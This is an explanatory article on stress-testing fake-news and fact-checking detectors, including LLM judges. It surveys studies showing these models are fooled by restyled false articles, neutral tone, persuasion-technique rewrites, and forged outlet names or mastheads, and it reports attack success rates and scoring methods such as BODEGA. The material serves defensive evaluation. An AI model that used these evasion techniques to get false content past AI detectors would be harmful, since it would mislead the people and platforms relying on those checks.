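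Suppose human reviewers find that 20 of the 80 rewritten false articles are no longer valid, including 12 of the 36 that passed. That leaves 24 valid articles that passed. Cen and colleagues would divide by all 80 and get 30%, which measures how often the attacker produces a valid false article that gets past the detector. Dividing by the 60 valid articles gives 40%, which measures how often the detector misses a valid false article. Both figures are useful, but they can't be compared with each other.

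Papers also define a successful attack differently. Cen and colleagues count any move away from "refuted" as a success, even if the new verdict is "not enough information". That change would be a serious failure on a platform that publishes everything the detector doesn't refute, but much less serious on one that sends uncertain cases to a person. In BODEGA's untargeted tests, any change of verdict counts, including a change from wrong to right. Its targeted tests use only non-credible items that the classifier first judged correctly, which is closer to what a deceiver wants.

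### The BODEGA score

The attack success rate doesn't show how much the attacker had to change. BODEGA combines both in one score for each item:

BODEGA score = confusion score × semantic score × character score.

The confusion score is 1 if the classifier changes its verdict and 0 if it doesn't, so a failed attack scores zero however well written it is. The semantic score penalises changes in meaning. It comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. The character score penalises visible edits:

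character score = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text),

where the edit distance is the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. If an alteration changes the verdict and has a semantic score of 0.80 and a character score of 0.95, its BODEGA score is 0.76. The change from 1986 to 1987 replaced one character in a text of about 260, so its character score was above 0.99.

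The overall result is the average score across all items, including failures. An average of 0.45 could mean that half the attacks succeeded with a score of 0.90 each, or that 90% succeeded with a score of 0.50 each. A tester should therefore report the three components as well.

The character score also makes BODEGA a poor measure of attacks that rewrite a whole article. A fluent rewrite that keeps the same falsehood but uses completely different words would score badly because so many characters had changed. For these attacks, the success rate after people have checked the labels is more informative.

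### Why a good or bad result can mislead

Some of the variation between results is chance. Training a detector and generating rewrites with a language model both involve random choices. The random seed, the number that determines those choices, can affect which items fool the detector. A result from one seed may not hold for another, so testers should repeat the experiment with different seeds and report the spread. Small samples add more uncertainty. With 36 successes in 80 articles, the success rate is 45%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 56%.

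A weak detector can have a misleadingly low attack success rate. If it catches only 10 of 100 false articles and still catches all 10 after they are altered, the attack success rate is zero, even though it missed the other 90. One of BODEGA's classifiers had an F1 of only 0.49 on propaganda before any attack, while the best one on fact-checking had 0.97. Attack results for two such different detectors mean little without their starting scores.

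Many published tests also use small or old models. Leite and colleagues chose open models with no more than 8 billion parameters because companies change or withdraw proprietary models without notice, and larger open models need more computing power than most research groups have. A newer or larger detector won't necessarily resist the same attacks. GPT-5 was vulnerable to fabricated evidence, and in BODEGA the larger models were often easier to fool than a smaller one.

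A defence needs testing against attacks that its developers didn't use in training, because it can look strong if they test it only on the attack they built it for. The contest organisers trained one classifier on examples from BERT-ATTACK, an older method that replaces words. On propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK changed 32% of this classifier's verdicts, compared with 70% for a classifier without that training. But two of the contest teams still changed 93% and 97% of its verdicts. On fact-checking, the training didn't help against BERT-ATTACK, which changed 79% of verdicts with the training and 77% without it. The two classifiers used different underlying models, so the comparison isn't exact, and nobody checked whether the altered propaganda sentences kept their meaning.

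### Using published test sets

Testers should normally start with published test sets instead of writing new deceptive material. New fabrications could leak, and someone would have to check all their labels. Published sets also let testers compare detectors on the same items. Liu and colleagues describe several that suit evidence-based fact-checkers:

- FEVER 2.0 has 1,174 claims, most of them written to defeat fact-checkers.
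- FoolMeTwice has true and false claims that people wrote in a multiplayer game, with fewer word patterns that give away the answer.
- VitaminC uses factual revisions to Wikipedia to create claims that state opposing facts.
- SufficientFacts removes information from the evidence, to test whether a fact-checker notices when it no longer has enough.

The 2024 contest organisers also published their human judgements of altered texts, which a tester can use to check a similarity measure before relying on it.

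These sets draw heavily on Wikipedia, and a recent model may have seen the answers during training. Nobody adapted the items to the detector under test, so a good score shows only that the detector can resist a deceiver who doesn't adapt to it. To test it against a more persistent deceiver, a tester can use BODEGA to alter items from existing collections and record the number of queries, without inventing new false stories.

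## Finding out which cues the detector trusts

A poor score on a published test set doesn't show why a detector failed, but a tester can find the cause by changing one input at a time, such as the evidence or the outlet's name, and leaving the rest alone. If the verdict stays the same when the decisive evidence changes, or changes when only the outlet's name does, the detector relies on a cue that a deceiver could exploit.

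### Hiding the evidence

The simplest test of an evidence-based fact-checker is to remove the evidence and keep the claims. A detector given only the sentence "Inspectors found lead in Eastmere's drinking water" should return "not enough information". If its output still matches the labels for most claims in a collection, it must be relying on the wording or on what it retained from its training text.

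Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, ran a version of this test on FEVER. They trained BERT, a language model then commonly used for such tasks, on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same one of the three labels. NSMN, a leading FEVER system that also used the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher.

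The wording was such a strong clue to whether a claim was false because annotators had often written false claims by negating true ones. As a result, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data were in refuted claims, as were 90% of the occurrences of "yet to".

Ranking phrases by this percentage isn't a good way to find shortcuts, because a phrase that occurs only once, in a refuted claim, scores 100%. Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information instead, which also takes account of how common a phrase is:

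LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l)).

Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the collection that are phrase w in a claim with label l, p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have that label, and p(l) is the label's share of all occurrences. Suppose a collection has a million phrase occurrences, a third of them in refuted claims. If "did not" occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in refuted claims, its score for "refuted" is nearly 700 times that of a phrase that occurs only once, in a refuted claim. A tester can compute these scores for any labelled collection before training a detector.

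The claim-only model's score might also have come partly from facts in the text it was first trained on. To check, the researchers trained a simpler network on the claims twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so general knowledge added little. A modern large language model retains far more from its training text, so a good score without evidence may come from memorized facts. Testers can rule this out by using claims about invented people or about events after the model's training text ends.

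The test also requires a collection that pairs claims with real evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the RoBERTa model scored 61.50% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.93% with the evidence. On two other collections, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, it scored higher from the claim alone than with the accompanying text. The paper points out that this text isn't evidence for or against the claim, so hiding it doesn't test whether a detector can use evidence.

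RoBERTa's gain of 27 points on FEVER also shows the limit of this test. A high claim-only score proves that a shortcut exists in the collection, but a detector that has the evidence might not use it. To find out whether it does, the tester has to keep the claim and change the evidence so that the right answer changes.

### Changing the evidence so that the answer flips

Suppose a detector has learned to answer "refuted" whenever a claim contains "did not" and "supported" otherwise. Two claims about Eastmere and two invented pieces of evidence are enough to expose it. The table gives the correct verdict for each combination:

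| Claim | Evidence: the plant closed for two days in March | Evidence: the plant stayed open throughout March |
|---|---|---|
| The plant did not close in March | Refuted | Supported |
| The plant closed in March | Supported | Refuted |

The detector gets both verdicts right with the first piece of evidence and both wrong with the second, so it scores 50%. No other rule that reads only the claim can do better, because each claim appears once with each label. The same is true of a rule that reads only the evidence. A detector has to compare the claim with the evidence to get all four verdicts right.

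Schuster and colleagues built 239 such sets by hand, containing 956 claim-evidence pairs. They started each set with a FEVER pair that NSMN had judged correctly and wrote a second pair with the same label and an opposing fact. They then matched each claim with the evidence from the other pair. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

All three detectors in the test scored below 60% on the newly created pairs. NSMN dropped from 81.8% on the original FEVER data to 58.7%, BERT from 86.2% to 58.3%, and an older network called ESIM from 80.8% to 55.9%. Despite these poor results, the detectors were making some use of the evidence. Three of the four pairs in each set are new, and a rule that reads only the claim and gets the original pair right will get just one of those three right, so it would score only 33% on the new pairs.

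Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024), in *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?*, repeated the experiment in Chinese. They took 250 pairs from CHEF, a collection of real-world Chinese claims, and used GPT-4 to create another 750. The best detector, a Chinese version of DeBERTa, fell from 86.69% on the original pairs to 57.84% on the new ones. Across all 1,000 pairs it scored 65.01%, and a weaker model, BERT-base, scored 49.06%. A rule that used only the claim would score 50%. Two native speakers agreed with the labels for 89% of the pairs they checked, so faulty labels can explain only part of the drop.

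In CHEF, the words that hinted at the label were about the claim's topic, not negation. "Virus" and "vaccine" were common in refuted claims, while "finance" and "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" were common in supported ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Chinese fact-checkers tend to avoid politics and economics and concentrate on everyday matters such as health. A detector trained on these claims could therefore learn to doubt true health news and accept false financial news. A tester who knew about the FEVER results and looked only for negation would miss this pattern.

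### Training the shortcut out

Once testers know the shortcut, they can try to make it useless during training. Schuster and colleagues did this by giving more weight to examples that contradict the pattern, such as supported claims that contain "did not". After reweighting, the share of "did not" occurrences labeled "refuted" fell from 83% to 35%, about what one would expect with three equally common labels.

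The improvement was small. BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On ordinary FEVER claims, where the shortcut still works, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.6% and ESIM's from 80.8% to 76.0%. The reweighting had almost removed the link between the tell-tale phrases and the labels, so most of the remaining errors must have other causes, such as subtler patterns or a poor ability to compare two sentences.

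*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) did better by training a second model to predict the label from the claim alone. During training, the method combines the two models' predictions so that the main model learns less from examples the claim-only model already gets right, which encourages it to use the evidence. The method then discards the claim-only model. It raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points, to 66.25%.

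That method requires knowing that the shortcut is in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a small, weak model to pick up the easy patterns and then training the main model to rely on other patterns. Accuracy rose from 55.13% to 59.95% on the symmetric test but fell from 85.61% to 81.97% on ordinary FEVER claims. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) also works without a description of the shortcut, and raised accuracy on the symmetric test from 63.1% to about 65.5%. The starting scores differ between papers, so the gains are easier to compare than the final scores. Even with the largest gain, the detector still got about a third of the pairs wrong.

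A better score also doesn't prove that the shortcut has gone. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), whose test sets include the symmetric FEVER pairs, found that debiasing made the bias easier to extract from the model's internal representations. If the bias is still there, further training on ordinary data might bring the shortcut back, so a tester should repeat the symmetric test after every update.

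Training on examples like those in the test can also help some models. DeBERTa's performance gap narrowed as Zhang and colleagues added more symmetric examples to the training data. Weaker models didn't benefit in the same way, which the researchers attribute to the models' own limits.

### How LLM judges rate news outlets

Usually only the company that built an LLM judge can count phrases in its training text, so outside testers have to infer its cues from its answers. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) did this with six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They gave each model the text of a news outlet's homepage and asked whether the outlet was reliable, what its political leaning was, and which keywords justified the rating. They then compared the models' ratings of 2,286 outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company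 whose staff assess news sites against published standards.

The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They were less accurate for the outlets NewsGuard considered reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rated 32% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. All six models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text and legitimate right-leaning outlets share some of the vocabulary, rather than because the models have a partisan preference.

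The researchers also hid the evidence from the models, showing them only the outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore reproduce most of their performance from what they had learned about the outlet in training. As with the claim-only tests, this doesn't prove that they ignored the homepage when they had it, but it means that good agreement with NewsGuard isn't evidence that a model has assessed the page.

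Giving a model the means to investigate doesn't guarantee that it will. In an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), Gemini and GPT-4o mini acted as agents that could open pages and search the web while rating 71 outlets. Gemini searched the web for 23% of the outlets and opened particular articles for 21%. GPT-4o mini searched for 20% and opened articles for 33%. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they described search as a fallback and barred the agents from looking up human ratings.

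The keywords suggest that the models judge by tone. They described reliable outlets with terms such as "neutral language" and "factual reporting", and unreliable ones with "sensationalism" and "conspiracy". But keywords, like other justifications, may not reflect how a model reached its rating.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) describes an experiment that altered the text itself, and its results suggest a different conclusion. The researchers collected real web pages that disagreed on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", without their web addresses, and asked it to answer from those passages alone. They measured each passage's win rate, the share of these pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer, then changed one feature of a passage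 at a time and measured again. Making a passage more obviously relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered it.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Rating an outlet from its homepage is a different task from answering a question with two passages, and the studies used different models. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was on a five-point scale, and found little correlation between those ratings and the win rates. To find out whether a detector relies on tone, a tester therefore has to rewrite articles in a different tone and compare the verdicts, rather than just ask the detector.

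### The same facts from a different source

A tester can isolate the effect of a source by swapping it while keeping the facts the same. If the sources are real outlets, though, the model may have read their reporting on the fact in question. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources. Each of their 7,440 test items contains two tables about a fictional person, place, organisation or other subject. The tables give different but equally plausible values for one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model has to choose between them.

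The researchers record the model's probability for each answer when neither table has a source. They then name a source for each table and measure the change. Suppose a model gives 50% to a birth year of 1962 without sources. If this rises to 65% when the table with 1962 comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user, the registry has a preference score of 15 points. The researchers present each item with the tables in both orders, because models often favour whichever table comes first.

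They tested 13 openly available models from four families. Overall, government agencies came first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. (Repeating a claim could reverse these preferences, which is a separate weakness.)

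These civil registries didn't exist, so the models had no record of their accuracy and could only respond to the words in their names. Favouring a registry over an anonymous account is reasonable when there is nothing else to go on, but a deceiver can invent such a name as easily as the researchers did. Naming any source may matter more than which one it is. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, a government source had a preference score of 29.6 points against a table marked as having no source, but only 3.4 points against a social media user.

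The researchers also let the models mark the question as unanswerable, which was the correct response to two equally plausible tables. Most models gave this option a low probability, and the order of preference stayed the same for 11 of the 13. Asking the models directly which of two sources was more credible often produced misleading answers. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model stated a significant preference opposite to the one it showed when choosing between facts.

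The setting is artificial because the facts are in tables, the models can't reason step by step before answering, and the competing claims are equally plausible, which real claims rarely are. The results show that a source's name can decide between such claims, but not how often it would outweigh good evidence.

### The same article under a different masthead

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) compared the influence of an outlet's name with that of the article's content. They showed image-reading models pictures of news pages with the name of one of eight real outlets at the top, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, yes or no. They measured the log-odds of "yes", which are positive when "yes" is more likely than "no" and negative when it is less likely.

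With neutral articles, the average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their main model, ranged from +6.32 (a probability of about 99.8%) for *The New York Times* to −4.59 (about 1%) for the *National Enquirer*. The ranking was close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, so the model's ratings of these outlets are mostly reasonable in ordinary use. Exceptions included the *Daily Mail*, which the model rated higher than the website did.

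The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. The well-sourced version names its sources and refers to public records, while the "red-flag" version cites anonymous sources and has a sensational tone. The table gives the average log-odds, with the equivalent probabilities in brackets:

| | Well-sourced version | Red-flag version |
|---|---|---|
| Four high-credibility outlets | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
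| Four low-credibility outlets | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

The model favoured the badly sourced article from a respected outlet over the well-sourced article from a disreputable one. Changing the outlet moved the log-odds by 5.83 on average, while switching between the well-sourced and badly sourced versions moved them by 3.25. Liao and Cao call the ratio of these figures, 1.79, the source-override index. An index above 1 means the cue affects the answer more than the content does. The respected outlets appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one, which may have added to the gap, but without any outlet name the two layouts differed by only about 1 point.

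Liao and Cao calculated the same index for five cues in seven models:

| Cue | Lowest index | Highest index | Models above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet's name | 0.44 | 3.44 | 5 of 7 |
| Web address shown on the page | 0.06 | 3.13 | 4 of 7 |
| Page layout | 0.21 | 1.12 | 1 of 7 |
| Well-known author | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 of 7 |
| Named expert in the text | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 of 7 |

The single high result for layout came from a small model and wasn't statistically significant. A logo without a readable name also had an effect, although in the main model it was smaller than the name's. The cues that outweighed content were mainly those that identify the outlet, and a famous byline or a quoted expert couldn't replace them.

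The models had to say whether the *source* was credible, and an outlet's name is highly relevant to that. A model might answer differently if asked whether the story was true, so an index above 1 doesn't show that a respected name would make it accept a false claim. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so these figures also don't show how heavily larger models depend on the same cues.

An instruction can nearly remove the effect. When Liao and Cao told the main model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet, the index fell from 1.79 to 0.05. But for the respected outlets, the difference between the well-sourced and red-flag versions grew from 3.29 to 8.02. The model now relied far more on named sources and public records that it couldn't check, so the instruction replaced one easily faked cue with another.

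### Confirming who published an article

Deceivers already impersonate real outlets. In the Doppelganger campaign, which investigators exposed in 2022, the operators copied the websites of outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*, including their logos and layouts. They put the copies at similar web addresses and filled them with articles the outlets had never published. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice announced it had seized 32 web domains used in the campaign, which it said the Russian government had directed.

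The image tests suggest that such a site could mislead an LLM judge because it copies the real outlet's name and logo. They don't show how a model would respond to a slightly altered address, because the address test compared the real address of *The New York Times* with that of InfoWars, a conspiracy website. A tester can find out by showing the detector the same article and masthead twice, once with the outlet's real address and once with a similar address that the outlet doesn't control. If the verdict stays the same, the detector isn't checking who published the page.

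The remedy is to look up the publisher instead of reading its name off the page. The detector's operator keeps a list of outlets and the domains they own. When an article arrives, the system checks the domain it downloaded the page from against this list. An address shown in a screenshot doesn't count, because anyone can edit a picture, but the system can search the outlet's website for the article. Failing to find it there is a reason for suspicion but not proof of forgery, since outlets change headlines and delete articles.

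A small newspaper may be missing from the list, and the system should then treat its identity as unconfirmed, not its report as false.

Confirming the publisher also doesn't prove that a story is true. Suppose 99% of a newspaper's articles are true, but one in ten pages under its name is an imitation carrying a false article. A page under that name is then true only about 89% of the time (0.90 × 0.99). Looking up the publisher removes the imitations and brings the figure back to 99%. It can't catch the 1% of the newspaper's own articles that are false, which would include the Eastmere story if the newspaper had been fooled by it.

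## Testing with false text rewritten to sound credible

Looking up the publisher stops a deceiver from using another outlet's name, but the deceiver can still imitate that outlet's style. To measure the effect, researchers use a language model to rewrite articles or claims in a different style without changing the facts, then check whether the detector changes its verdict. Reported drops in detector performance range from about 3 points to almost complete failure. Good evidence protects a detector fairly well against a single rewritten falsehood, but much less well against a deceiver who can choose the most effective of many rewrites. Even with good evidence, a detector can still reject true claims that are worded unusually.

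### False news in a mainstream style

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) tested 13 detectors on whole articles from PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN, with equal numbers of true and false articles. Ten of the detectors were trained on other articles from the same collection, and the other three were LLMs that judged the articles without web search. The researchers used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to rewrite the false test articles in the style of CNN and the true ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*. A detector that relies on style should mistake some false articles for true ones and some true ones for false.

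All 13 did worse on the rewritten articles. The table gives the macro F1 of three of them, in per cent, before and after the rewriting:

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the collection | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 as a judge | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA 2 (13B) as a judge | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

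LLaMA 2 lost 38 points on LUN, the largest drop in the study. When half the articles are false, a detector that gives every article the same label has a macro F1 of 33.3%, and any lower score means it is wrong more often than right. LLaMA 2 scored below 33.3% on all three collections, though only slightly on PolitiFact.

RoBERTa lost only 3 points on GossipCop, which is harder to interpret. Style may have been a weaker cue there, since true and false celebrity stories both tend to read like gossip. RoBERTa could also have been using shortcuts that survive a change of style, such as which celebrities a story is about, so the small loss doesn't show that it was classifying stories by their accuracy.

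Wu and colleagues repeated the test with other outlets. Rewriting the false articles to imitate *The New York Times* instead of CNN made little difference, raising RoBERTa's score on LUN from 52.5% to 53.6%. Rewriting the true articles to imitate *The Sun*, a British tabloid, instead of the *National Enquirer* raised the score from 52.5% to 68.3%, with the false articles unchanged. More than half of RoBERTa's 30-point loss therefore depended on how GPT-3.5 had rewritten the true articles.

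A deceiver has no reason to rewrite true news as tabloid copy, so the headline losses overstate what a deceiver would gain by restyling a false article. The losses also show that a detector may reject a true story because it reads like a tabloid.

### Training a detector to give the same verdict in every style

Wu and colleagues also built a more robust detector, SheepDog, by adding restyled articles to the training data. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in the style of a reliable source and one in the style of an unreliable source. SheepDog then learns to give all three versions the same verdict. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

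L = L_style + L_news + L_reasons.

L_news is the usual penalty for giving the original article the wrong label. L_style penalises disagreement between the verdict on the original and the verdicts on the two rewritten versions. It is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P, Q) = the sum over both labels of P(label) × ln(P(label) / Q(label)).

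Suppose the Eastmere article is in the training data with the label "fake". The detector gives a 90% probability of "fake" to the original and to a sensational version, but only 40% to a sober version. The sensational version adds no penalty because its probability matches the original's. For the sober version, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.6), or 0.55, so L_style is about 0.28. L_news is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. Most of the penalty so far comes from the gap between the original and the sober version. The detector could close that gap by lowering its probability for the original, but that would raise L_news. The better way to lower the total is to give the sober version a higher probability of "fake".

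L_reasons trains the detector to identify why an article is false. GPT-3.5 picks reasons, such as a lack of credible sources, from a fixed list, and SheepDog has to predict them for all three versions. For true articles, the correct answer is that none apply.

On the rewritten test articles, SheepDog scored 81.0% on PolitiFact, 74.5% on GossipCop and 85.6% on LUN. It is built on RoBERTa, so the fairest comparison is with RoBERTa's scores of 76.2%, 71.0% and 52.5%. On ordinary articles, SheepDog also did slightly better than RoBERTa on PolitiFact and GossipCop, and 11 points better on LUN. In one example, a false article claimed that cannabis oil cures cancer. RoBERTa flagged the original but not two restyled versions, while SheepDog flagged all three.

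Nearly all the improvement came from the restyled training articles. Without them, SheepDog's score on the rewritten LUN articles fell to 53.3%, about the same as RoBERTa's. Without the reasons, it fell only to 84.8%.

The large gain on LUN is partly due to the collection itself. Its false articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a recognisable style, and Wu and colleagues think this makes ordinary detectors especially dependent on style. SheepDog beat the best of the other 13 detectors in each test by an average of 15.7 points on LUN, but by less than 3 on the other two collections.

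SheepDog's accuracy also depended on the style of its training text. It scored about 86% on the rewritten LUN articles when the unreliable-style training versions were all sensational, but about 77% when they were all emotional. A deceiver may write in a style that the defender didn't include. A detector that gives consistent verdicts can also be wrong, because it could accept all three versions of a new falsehood.

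### Neutral tone read as a sign of truth

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested a narrower change than imitating an outlet. They used a language model to make each article more positive, more negative or more neutral without changing the facts.

Earlier research had linked negative sentiment to false news and positive sentiment to true news, so the researchers began by rewriting true articles to sound negative and false ones to sound positive. RoBERTa's macro F1 fell from 81.3% to 59.8% on PolitiFact and from 74.1% to 58.0% on GossipCop. SheepDog lost about 11 and 6 points, respectively. LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, used as a judge without further training, lost 5 and 4 points, though it started from lower scores than both trained detectors.

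They then looked at LLaMA 3.1's errors for each tone separately. The figures for GossipCop show how often it changed a verdict that had been correct for the original article:

| Tone after rewriting | False articles it now accepted | True articles it now rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 of 267 (10%) | 260 of 633 (41%) |
| Negative | 34 of 267 (13%) | 299 of 633 (47%) |
| Neutral | 128 of 267 (48%) | 81 of 633 (13%) |

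The model treated a neutral tone as a sign of truth and any strong tone, positive or negative, as a sign of falsehood. The pattern for false articles was the same on PolitiFact, where the model classified 10 of 22 as true after neutral rewriting, 4 after positive rewriting and 2 after negative rewriting. This weakness matters more than the losses in the first test because a deceiver who wants to pass as a news agency would write neutrally anyway.

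The 48% is an attack success rate, which leaves out the false articles that LLaMA 3.1 had already missed before rewriting. The GossipCop test had 792 false articles, and the model caught only 267 of the originals. After neutral rewriting, it missed 128 of those but caught 62 that it had previously missed, for a total of 201. Its recall therefore fell from 34% to 25%. For anyone who wanted to use this judge, that drop is a smaller problem than its failure to catch two-thirds of the unaltered false articles.

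An expert compared 30 of the rewritten PolitiFact articles with the originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral articles kept their facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones did, mostly because the language model had changed quotations to make them gloomier. Some of the "true" articles that detectors rejected in the first test may therefore have become false when they were rewritten. The sample is small, so even the neutral articles could have an error rate of up to about 26%.

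The researchers' own detector, AdSent, removes tone from articles. A language model rewrites every training article neutrally, and LLaMA 3.1 learns to classify the rewritten versions. The system rewrites each new article in the same way before classifying it. SheepDog instead learns to ignore style and classifies articles as published. AdSent's rewriting step can introduce errors, because if it changes a fact, the classifier receives only the changed version.

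On neutral articles, AdSent scored 87.8% on PolitiFact and 78.3% on GossipCop, while SheepDog scored 83.0% and 39.6%. SheepDog's GossipCop score was low because it marked 93% of the neutral true articles as fake, the opposite of LLaMA 3.1's error. This is surprising because SheepDog's training included neutral versions of articles. A detector trained to resist one set of rewritten articles can still fail badly on another set that sounds similar.

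Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested AdSent on material that differed from its training data. On Wu and colleagues' restyled PolitiFact articles, it scored between 84% and 88%, about 5 points above SheepDog in each of the four tests. The PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so a 5-point lead amounts to four or five articles. AdSent also uses a far larger language model than SheepDog, so the neutral rewriting may account for only part of the lead.

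In a harder test, both detectors were trained on PolitiFact and then applied to articles from LUN. SheepDog scored 66.3% on the original articles and 59.7% on versions with a neutral tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues report that AdSent scored higher on both and lost less from the change of tone. When SheepDog was trained on LUN itself, with many more articles, it had scored 93.0% on the original LUN articles, about 27 points higher than when it was trained on PolitiFact. Imitating other outlets' style had lowered its LUN score by only about 7 points. A deceiver who writes about a new subject may get a similar advantage without copying anyone's style.

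### Machine-written text marked as fake

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found that detectors were better at catching false articles written by ChatGPT than those written by people. They trained ten detectors on true articles by people, and on false articles by both people and ChatGPT. The detectors caught at least 98% of ChatGPT's false articles, but only 56% to 78% of the false articles by people on GossipCop and 30% to 68% on PolitiFact.

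The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detectors accepted only 24% to 58% of these paraphrases as true on GossipCop and 26% to 60% on PolitiFact. One version of RoBERTa accepted 81% of the true GossipCop articles written by people but only 24% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases kept nearly the same meaning according to an automatic measure, and two of the researchers rated them about as authentic as the originals.

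This result comes from the training data, in which every machine-written article was false. Machine authorship therefore predicted the label perfectly and became a shortcut. Wu and colleagues' detectors were trained on the original articles in their collections, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote both the true and the false test articles, so machine authorship couldn't separate the two classes. The studies therefore don't contradict each other. A detector can accept too much machine-written text or reject too much of it, depending on the examples it was trained on.

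A detector with this shortcut would probably reject an accurate notice that Eastmere's water utility had drafted with a language model, and a deceiver could avoid suspicion by writing the lead story by hand. The shortcut also becomes less useful as honest publishers adopt language models. Su and colleagues cite a count that found machine-written articles rose by 79% on mainstream news sites and by 342% on misinformation sites between January 2022 and April 2023.

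To fix this, the researchers added ChatGPT's paraphrases of true articles to the training data. The detectors then correctly classified 88% to 97% of machine-written true articles. In 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and collection, they also caught more of the human-written false articles, with gains of up to 32 points. The exception was a small version of RoBERTa on PolitiFact, which lost 3 points. A company that adds machine-written fakes to its training data should therefore add machine-written true articles too.

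### Single claims rewritten with persuasion techniques

A text classifier can do little more than look for better cues. Restyling should do less harm to a fact-checker that compares claims with evidence. Leite and colleagues tested this on about 14,000 claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS, which a language model rewrote using 15 persuasion techniques, including slogans, appeals to patriotism, attacks on someone's reputation and vague wording. The fact-checkers classified claims as true or false, either from the claim alone or with the correct evidence provided.

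Ordinary edits (synonyms, typing errors, paraphrases, chatty wording, and translation into German and back) lowered the fact-checkers' accuracy by at most 10 points when they had the correct evidence. Rewriting the text with a randomly chosen persuasion technique lowered accuracy by up to 17.9 points, the drop for RoBERTa on FEVER, from 94.3% to 76.4%. When the attacker could see the fact-checker's scores and choose the most damaging of the 15 versions, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 16.4%. The other two fact-checkers, Llama 3 (about 8 billion parameters) and Mistral (about 7 billion), did about as badly.

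These accuracy figures combine false claims that the fact-checker accepts with true claims that it rejects. For RoBERTa on FEVER, the attack success rates were:

| | Claim only | With the correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, random version | 31% | 7% |
| False claims accepted, worst version | 99.6% | 76% |
| True claims rejected, random version | 22% | 39% |
| True claims rejected, worst version | 99.8% | 100% |

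With the correct evidence, a random rewrite of a false claim fooled the fact-checker only 7% of the time, and 4% on FEVEROUS. Most of the 17.9-point loss came from true claims. The fact-checker is therefore more likely to misjudge an accurate claim written as a patriotic slogan than a false one written the same way.

The design of the test may have led the fact-checker to reject more true claims. Adding an appeal to popularity to a true claim introduces an assertion that the evidence doesn't cover, and the fact-checker couldn't answer "not enough information". With only "true" and "false" available, it may have labeled any claim without full support as false. A system with the third option might have sent many of these claims to a person instead.

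If each of the 15 versions of a false claim succeeded independently at the random rate, at least one would succeed for 66% of claims on FEVER and about 45% on FEVEROUS. The actual worst-version figures are fairly close, at 76% and 43%.

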